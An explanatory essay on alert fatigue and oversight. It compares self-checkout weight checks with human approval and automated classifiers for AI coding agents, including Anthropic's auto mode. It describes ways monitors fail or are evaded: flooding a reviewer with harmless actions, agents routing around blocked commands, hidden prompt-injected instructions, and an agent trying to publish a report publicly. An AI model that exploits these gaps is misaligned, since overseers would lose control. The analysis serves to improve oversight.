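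Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions, and the system flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. If 2% of the actions are harmful, it flags 160 of the 200 harmful actions and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. *Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 160 out of 650, or about one in four. If only 0.1% are harmful, the system flags eight of the ten harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, so about one flag in sixty is correct. Harmful actions are twenty times rarer in the second case, but the overseer still has about 508 flags to answer, compared with 650 in the first.

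In general, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-alert rate f:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The next table shows the same system at three thresholds, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Flags if 2% are harmful | Flags if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
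| High | 50% | 0.65% | 163, of which 3 in 5 are correct | 70, of which 1 in 14 is correct |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 650, of which 1 in 4 is correct | 508, of which 1 in 63 is correct |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 2,150, of which 1 in 11 is correct | 2,008, of which 1 in 211 is correct |

At a 2% base rate, moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 30 more harmful actions but adds 1,470 false alerts, or 49 for each extra catch. At a 0.1% base rate, the same move adds about 1,000 false alerts for each extra catch.

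How readily the system should call for a person depends on how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary call. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assigns a penalty of 1 to calling a person about a safe action and 50 to letting through an action that should be blocked. If every call carries a penalty of 1, the system should call whenever the chance of serious harm is above one in 50. When 2% of actions are harmful, the middle and low thresholds have the same total penalty, and the threshold with the lowest total lies between them, flagging about 89% of harmful actions. When 0.1% are harmful, the high threshold has the lowest total penalty of the three. With the same equipment and penalties, the system should therefore call for a person less readily where harm is rare.

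But a cost of 50 is far too low for an action that could leak a company's source code. At a cost of 5,000, the low threshold would have the lowest overall cost of the three even at 0.1%. An overseer could set a low threshold for actions that touch a live database and a high one for edits to scratch files.

### The weight check

Three companies in the 2018 study by ECR Retail Loss had switched off their weight checks to reduce the number of alerts. One of them expected losses to rise but thought the change was worth it. Others had considered doing the same but decided against it, and one described the scales as "our safety net".

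The strongest evidence for keeping the weight check comes from one grocer. Compared with its stores without self-checkout, losses were 147% higher where the machines did not check weight and 52% higher where they did. It is fairer to compare the two kinds of machine with each other, and on that comparison the stores whose machines did not check weight lost about 60% more.

Even this is shaky, because the grocer had 740 stores with the check and only 32 without it, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

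Another retailer kept the check but relaxed it. Its machines ignore the first mismatch in a transaction and call the attendant only for later ones. About 18 months after the change, the company had not found a big increase in shrinkage, and its customers were a lot happier. This is one interviewee's account, with no figures and no definition of "big". If the company counted its stock once a year, it had only one or two counts for measuring shrinkage since the change.

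The rule makes some sense, though. If false mismatches usually come one at a time, ignoring the first removes most false alerts, and the machine still calls the attendant when a customer bags several unscanned items. The shop misses customers who leave out a single item, but they probably cost it the least.

Some retailers switch off the weight check only at peak times. This reduces the attendant's alerts when she is busiest, but that is also when she has the least time to watch for the problems the check would catch. Video software can instead screen each weight alert and pass on only those that seem to need a person. This raises precision without changing the scale's tolerance, although the software will sometimes dismiss a real problem.

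A supplier of self-checkout technology told ECR Retail Loss that companies which turned off the check had made a mistake, but suppliers have an interest in saying so. A retailer thought it would be very hard to turn the check back on without annoying customers. Widening the tolerance by a few grams is probably easier to reverse. ECR Retail Loss favours adjusting the check over abandoning it and suggests that low-risk stores could use fewer security measures, which agrees with the base-rate arithmetic.

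Retailers rate weight checks higher than attendants do. ECR Retail Loss' *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail* (2022) surveyed 93 retailers and found that 71% of the grocers used weight checks, compared with 30% of the other retailers. Both groups rated them their most effective measure, but many respondents declined to choose, and the ratings are informed opinion, mostly from people who work in loss prevention. Attendants, who have to answer the alerts, put weight checks among the two least effective of six technologies. ECR Retail Loss suggests that their experience of false alarms may explain the low rating.

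Both could be right, because a check can prevent a lot of loss and still waste a lot of an attendant's time. Neither survey shows the net effect, which depends on what else attendants would notice with that time.

### Why people stop responding to flags

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in a person's attention to flags as they accumulate, especially when most are false. The term covers several problems that need different remedies. An overseer may have too little time for each flag, may have learned to distrust the system, or may be bad at recognising something she rarely sees.

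**Too many flags at once.** *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York responded to nearly 1.3 million reminders from their electronic records system over three and a half years. The reminders suggested, for example, offering a vaccine or ordering a test. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given one.

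With a drop of that size, an extra reminder can reduce the total number a doctor acts on. Suppose a doctor who sees three reminders in a visit accepts 30% of them, or 0.9 per visit. With four reminders she would accept 21%, or 0.84. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop. The study compared different clinicians, and those who received more reminders may have received less useful ones, which they were right to ignore.

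The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. The number of reminders competing for attention during one visit does seem to matter, and for an attendant that would correspond to a rush at the machines more than to a long week. Ancker and colleagues did not time anyone, so the study is only indirect evidence that people spend less time on each flag. Contrary to the idea of overload, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders, perhaps because their patients took more medicines.

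About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode 99.9% of its repeats. When an agent asks again for permission to run a command, the person will probably give the same answer with less thought. Software that reuses the first answer would avoid the second flag, but a command that is harmless in one folder can be destructive in another.

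Ancker and colleagues also checked whether people get used to an alert over time. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Responses to only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, peaked early and then fell, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. They cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, but also a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. So we can't safely assume that attention falls steadily with every flag a person has seen.

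**Learned distrust.** *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared an alarm that sounds too often with one that sounds too seldom. In the experiment, 32 students steered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a fault in half of 80 short trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

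Students with the false alarms scored 2.04 on the standard measure of sensitivity, which shows how well they told faults from normal readings. Students whose alarm missed most faults scored 2.61, and students with no alarm scored 3.03. The alarm that gave false alarms also caught every fault, yet students did worse with it than with no alarm. They also steered worse than students with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. They had apparently started to check the gauge themselves, although silence from this alarm always meant that nothing was wrong.

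The students still agreed with 93% of the alarm's correct warnings, compared with 96% for the perfect alarm, and they wrongly accepted 35% of the false ones. However, more than half of this alarm's warnings were correct, compared with one in four or one in sixty in the agent example. Dixon and colleagues had also told the students what kind of error to expect, and each group had only about eight people.

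Later results are mixed. In 2011, Rice and McCarley found the same imbalance between false alarms and misses, but it shrank when the false alarms were less conspicuous. In a 2009 experiment by Rice, false alarms and misses each reduced people's trust in the alarm, both when it sounded and when it was silent.

Hospital wards provide some evidence from real work. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of devices that track signs such as pulse and breathing, covers 48 studies that looked at alerts. Thirty found mostly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. Several linked frequent, unspecific alerts to slower or weaker responses, and in some cases staff disabled or avoided the alarms. On a ward, though, it is hard to tell whether staff respond less because they distrust the alarms or because they have too many to answer.

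People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a 2005 image-search study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and describes it as stubborn.

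*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was there, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. In signal detection terms, the searcher is a second detector with her own threshold, which she raises when targets are rare.

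The average effect is probably smaller than published studies suggest. Smaller studies tended to report more extreme shifts, a common sign that journals have favoured striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and in recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells it appeared only with such feedback. An overseer seldom finds out whether an approval was correct, so the shift may be smaller for her than in the laboratory.

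Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched for common or rare targets, and attribute most of the misses to this drifting. Obvious remedies have done little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms.

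When an overseer looks only at what the system flags, precision rather than the base rate of harm determines how rare harmful actions seem to her. At the middle threshold with a 0.1% base rate, one flag in 63 is correct, which is close to the rarest condition in Wolfe's experiment. The system flags eight of the ten harmful actions, and if she misses 30% of those, she stops between five and six. At the low threshold, the system would flag nine or ten. Even if she still missed only 30% of those, she would stop just one more and would have 1,500 more flags to check.

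Cutting an overseer's lanes from six to three halves the number of flags she gets and gives her more time for each, but it doesn't change the proportion that are correct. If that was one in 63, she still has good reason to distrust the system and still rarely sees a harmful action. Changing that requires a higher threshold or a better detector.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

The earlier cost calculation assumed that a person judges every flag correctly, however many came before it. Turan simulated what happens if the person gets tired. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100 for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Every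 action that scored at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the others ran without review.

The chance that the reviewer judges the nth action correctly is:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions she can review before she starts to tire. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. She is 80% reliable at the 35th and 50% reliable at the 50th. From the 65th onwards she is 20% reliable, so she approves four out of five dangerous actions.

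A dangerous action can therefore get through because the system never flagged it or because the reviewer was too tired to stop it. Sending more actions to her reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan varied the threshold to find the best balance:

| Capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
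|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If her capacity is 25, sending her 80 of the 125 actions lets about 35 dangerous ones through, and sending her all 125 lets about 47 through. Sending her everything allows about 12 more dangerous actions, even though it seems the more cautious policy.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed curve. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved actions without close review, but we can't tell from their answers whether people start reviewing less carefully after ten approvals or after 200.

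The shape of the curve is also uncertain. The simulated reviewer tires with the total number of actions she has seen and never recovers, whereas a real one could take a break. She also tires equally from correct and false flags. Clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues, however, were affected by repeats and by the number of reminders in a visit, but not by their total workload. On the other hand, Turan's reviewer is unrealistically perfect when fresh.

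The order of the reviews also matters. In the simulation, reviewing an extra harmless action does damage only by using up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If she could review the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones to the end of the queue would never make her miss anything she would otherwise have caught. Agents propose actions one after another, so nobody can sort a whole day's requests in advance, but an overseer with several lanes waiting can answer the riskiest request first.

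Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's set were dangerous, and many were deliberately hard to judge. In ordinary use, harmful actions are much rarer and the reviewer would spend far more of her attention on harmless ones. Suppose the same curve, with a capacity of 25 and no rest, applied to the 10,000 actions with a 0.1% base rate, and the ten harmful ones came at random times. With the high threshold, the reviewer would stop three or four of them. With the middle or the low threshold, she would stop about two. The system would have flagged more of the harmful actions, but she would have been exhausted for most of the flags. (An attacker could exhaust her on purpose by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones.)

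Turan also had a language model label the actions as three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree with each other more or less than the simulated ones did. But a company must decide which flags count as false before it can calculate precision, and two reasonable people could read the same log and disagree about whether the threshold is too low.

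### Setting the threshold and the number of lanes together

Changing the threshold changes how many flags each lane raises, and therefore how many lanes one person can oversee. Suppose each agent takes 100 actions an hour, 2% of them harmful, and each flag takes one minute to answer. Suppose also that the overseer spends at most 36 minutes an hour answering flags, as in the earlier example with six lanes.

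| Threshold | Flags per lane each hour | Lanes she can answer | Harmful actions the system fails to flag each hour, over all lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.6 | 22 | 22 |
| Middle | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Low | 21.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

A manager can increase an overseer's lanes from five to 22 by raising the threshold for flagging an action. The overseer would be about as busy as before and answer each flag about as quickly, and a larger share of the flags would be correct. She would probably find the work more satisfying. But 11 times as many harmful actions would go unflagged, because there would be more agents and the system would flag a smaller share of their harmful actions. She would be unlikely to find many of these herself, since she would have only about a minute an hour left to watch each lane.

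It is safer to decide first how much unflagged harm to allow per lane, then choose the threshold that meets that limit, and then work out the number of lanes. If one person can oversee too few lanes to justify their wages, the company needs a better detector. A detector that flagged 95% of harmful actions and still only 5% of harmless ones would raise 6.8 flags per lane each hour. The overseer could still handle five lanes, and the number of harmful actions that went unflagged across them would fall from four every two hours to one.

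## Choosing between human approval and an automated first check

When a coding agent asks for approval to run a command, the user can approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, and suggested that many were approving by reflex. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, had put the figure at 93%.

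An approval rate can't show inattention by itself, because most of what an agent proposes is safe. If ten requests in 1,000 are harmful, a reviewer who reads every request and makes no mistakes approves 99%. A reviewer who refuses 30 approves 97%, whether those 30 include all the harmful ones or none. The rise from 93% to 97% may mean that users became careless, that agents proposed fewer bad actions, or that the users who refused most often switched approval off.

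Users' settings are better evidence that approval wears people out. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of them had rules covering either every command or every program in a language such as Python, which allows nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

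Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss the harm from these actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

An approval request may also give the user very little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effects (a few involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Incident reports leave out sessions where nothing went wrong, so they can't show how risky it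 is to turn off approval requests.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

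The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that replaces most approvals in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the average tester added almost nothing as a second check.

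The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, but Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to insert the command. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so some of the drop may be because those who reached 50 were more often fast clickers.

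With a sample this large, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger worry because the testers had no code of their own to lose, and one who read the command and didn't care would have given the same answer as one who never read it. It is also unclear how experienced they were, since Anthropic calls them testers in its text but, according to Willison, developers in its chart.

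The comparison also leaves out false alerts, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not report how often auto mode or the testers blocked harmless commands in these sessions. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, in the announcement that made it the default. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but pointed to the 11% it let through and wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of its resistance to attacks.

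These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures, but the gap is very wide. Even if developers guarding their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 41%, less than half the share that auto mode caught.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves. Someone working on a live database may prefer manual approval because the work is risky, and would then have more serious accidents under either system.

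### What people catch when they expect trouble

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw only a short description of the action caught 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the share the testers caught.

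Many of these requests were also hard to recognise. In one, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

The volunteers probably did better because reviewing was their whole task, they made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Their 13.6% result may therefore be due more to being used to approving commands than to any limit on what people can notice.

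Hossain and colleagues also tested whether more information helps. Each group of 20 saw a different display:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
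| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect of the steps | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers with more information got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, rather than only refusing more. Their score on the standard measure of sensitivity was roughly 1.3 with the first display and 1.8 with the last. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

Reviewers took twice as long per decision with the fuller displays and rated the work as much more demanding. An overseer who spends 36 minutes of each hour on requests could answer about 130 with the short description, or 65 with the best display. Giving reviewers enough information to judge well is therefore practical only if something else removes most of the requests first.

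### Plans instead of single commands

An agent can ask less often by seeking approval for a plan, its outline of what it intends to do. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions.

Users are evidently reading the plans, but the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot harm. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, so a user who rejects one may simply prefer another approach. To compare how well users spot harm in plans and in single commands, someone would have to put known faults into both and count how many people noticed.

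Even so, users will probably pay closer attention to a plan, because it comes at a natural pause, when they are already thinking about the task, and gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the usual request shows a raw command on a single line.

However, a plan can't reveal what goes wrong later. In the invoice example, a plan to add up the invoices and send the totals would have been harmless, but the agent departed from it because of instructions hidden in a supplier's note. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The paper recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing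 the user all the changes together. The user can then see what happened, but too late to prevent anything irreversible.

Reviewing plans is a good way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but a person or an automated check still has to review the agent's actions.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

In its usage study of February 2026, Anthropic measured how far users move from approving each action to interrupting as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The more experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user steps in.)

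Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, since a user who approves each action can refuse it when asked and rarely needs to interrupt. Other possible reasons it gives are that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that the default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards approval.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. The study didn't measure how many of those turns went wrong, so this could reflect either neglect or good judgement.

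Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons show that users were paying attention to progress, but not that they would have noticed a harmful command.

Claude Code provided some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These questions help someone overseeing several lanes, who is usually looking elsewhere, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

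### How the automated check decides

Auto mode lets an agent read files, search, and edit files inside its own project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not talk the classifier into approving something.

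The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons at length, but only about actions that the first one flagged. In March 2026, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alerts by about 95%, to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raised misses to 17% of dangerous ones.

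The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone discovered it afterwards, so the sample left out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history, which probably goes beyond the tidying the user asked for.

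In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks to test this weakness. In each task, the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the scope or the risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Test of an automated check | Material | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real dangerous actions, 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
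| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% | Not given |
| The same test, leaving out edits inside the project | 160 actions | 70% | 32% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |

The 17% and the 81% can both be right. More than a third of the actions Ji and colleagues examined were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The remaining actions were hard to classify because harmless and harmful ones looked alike, which also explains why false alerts rose from 0.4% to 32%. In signal detection terms, the classifier is less sensitive on ambiguous work. A developer who gives her agents vague instructions should therefore expect more misses than one who names the files and machines they may touch.

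Anthropic has since changed the check. For instance, it now tells the classifier the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether code is about to go somewhere public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% is not an updated version of the 17% figure.

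A classifier that reads only the command also can't always tell what the command will do, and better reasoning may not fix this. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. The command deletes temporary files in one project but source code in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means.

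The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so their results apply more to the method than to Anthropic's product. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks, compared with 19.7% in a simpler set-up with no approval. The rate fell to 6.7% with the researchers' own system, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, sends the resulting changes to the classifier, and undoes them if the classifier rejects them.

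They also built pairs of tasks that differed only in code hidden from view. Their classifier blocked 62% of the harmless tasks without the report of what had changed, but only 1% with the report. Like the volunteers with the fuller displays, the classifier could tell the cases apart when it had the report. The method can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a sent message, so the copy has to run without network access.

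### Prompts that let shoppers correct themselves

Shops also use an automated first check, in which on-screen prompts ask customers to check or rescan an item. The University of Leicester reports that customers correct themselves in more than 80% of cases, and The Grocer describes these prompts as the most effective nudge the study examined.

The 80% applies only to items the system has detected. Technology for identifying missed scans reduced losses by 9% in the same study, so a high rate of correction after a prompt doesn't mean most of the loss has gone.

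How much the prompts help the attendant depends on what happens to false alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, the system raised 21 correct flags and 97 false ones. If 80% of the customers with an unscanned item correct themselves, four correct flags remain. If the prompt also resolves 80% of the false alerts, perhaps because the customer confirms that everything is scanned, the attendant has 23 flags to answer instead of 118, and about one in six is correct, as before. But if she still has to answer every false alert, she has 101 flags and only one in 25 is correct, so she has nearly as much work and less reason to take each flag seriously.

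The remaining customers are also likely to be harder to deal with. Those who forgot an item have probably scanned it by now, which leaves the attendant with people who can't get the machine to accept an item and people who don't intend to pay. She has to tell them apart face to face.

Automated checks on agents work the same way. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way. But while rescanning an item fixes the shopper's problem, an agent's second attempt may be worse than its first. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. That agent had no ill intent, and one that deliberately works round the check is a harder problem.

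### Fewer requests and more lanes

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much approval work an automated first check can remove, using OpenAI's Codex. In the example, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do limited damage. Without the automated reviewer, a person would have had to approve each of the other 720. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, and the other three reach the user.

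The median time for the short description in the volunteer study was 16 seconds. At that rate, 720 requests would take more than three hours, while three requests would take half an hour even at ten minutes each.

An automated first check could let one person oversee far more lanes. Suppose the agent in each lane takes 100 actions an hour, 7.2 of them need approval, and each approval takes a minute. An overseer who spends 36 minutes an hour on approvals can handle five lanes. If the automated check sends her only three actions in 10,000 and each takes ten minutes, she has time to answer requests from 120 lanes.

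The number of harmful actions that get through depends on both the number of lanes and the quality of the check. The next table assumes that one action in 1,000 is harmful, so that each agent attempts one every ten hours, and that all of these reach the check. It uses the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers and auto mode's 17% miss rate from March. These rates come from different tests, so the results are only illustrative.

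| Who checks | Lanes | Harmful actions attempted in ten hours | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves each request | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Automated check | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Automated check | 25 | 25 | 4 |
| Automated check | 120 | 120 | 20 |

With the automated check, each agent does about a fifth as much harm as it does with human approval. An overseer could go from five agents to 25 without increasing the total harm, but 120 agents would do nearly five times as much harm as five did when she approved everything herself. With 120, she would also have only 12 seconds an hour to watch each agent. If the check missed 81% of harmful actions, as it did on the ambiguous tasks, four would get through with only five agents.

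The few cases that reach the overseer are harder than the ones she used to approve. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so she steps in after the agent has repeatedly failed to find an acceptable way forward. She hasn't been following its work and must first find out what it was trying to do. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read.

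The overseer also gets less practice. At three requests in 10,000 actions, an overseer with five agents would make a decision about once every seven hours. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator maintains the skill and awareness needed to take over, even though she has to take over in the most unusual situations. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Some of their evidence comes from people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays, so the size of the effect on overseers is uncertain.

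### Whether anyone is still overseeing the agent

Critics of these systems object that the person stays responsible but loses the means to supervise. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, argue that to oversee a system effectively, a person must know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. An approval request gives the user a chance to intervene in time, but often little of the knowledge, visibility, or control. The user can then become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure she had no real chance to prevent.

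In their fieldwork in a biology laboratory, an agent made an error that neither human approval nor auto mode would be likely to catch. Researchers asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result. A permission check looks for dangerous steps, such as deleting or leaking something, and the agent took none.

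Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make agents harder to supervise. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They describe this possible mechanism but did not measure it.

The main dispute is over which kind of human reviewer the automated check replaces. The testers in Anthropic's study exercised so little judgement that replacing them with auto mode loses very little. But Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards from someone who reads every request carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's team also warns that its automated reviewer does not guarantee security and does not check what happens inside the sandbox.

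The critics' remedies don't require going back to approving every command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for matters that need no judgement, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice doing the work without AI. Passi and Singh want employers to give overseers the time, training and authority to act on what they find, and to make incident records available for independent review.

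The testers caught so few dangerous commands that an automated check is the better choice for routine actions. The overseer can then approve only plans and the few actions that are irreversible or very costly, with enough information to judge them. In the example with five agents, this would cut the time she spends on requests from 36 minutes an hour to less than two. If her employer doesn't add lanes, she gains almost seven minutes an hour for each agent, which she could use to read how it reached its results.

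## Testing whether checks on flagged cases stop deliberate misuse

Many shops and many companies that run AI agents use *intervention-on-flag*, a design in which a person checks only what the system has flagged. This saves the overseer a great deal of time, but anyone who can avoid raising a flag isn't checked. Testing its equipment on ordinary customers won't show a retailer how many people can do this.

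In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, the system flagged 21 of the 30 who had left an item unscanned, a detection rate of 70%. Suppose 27 of the 30 had made an honest mistake and the other three were thieves who had learned what the system reacts to. If the system flagged 21 of the mistakes and none of the thieves, the detection rate would still be 70%. Better equipment could raise the rate to 90% by catching every mistake, without making the thieves any more likely to be caught.

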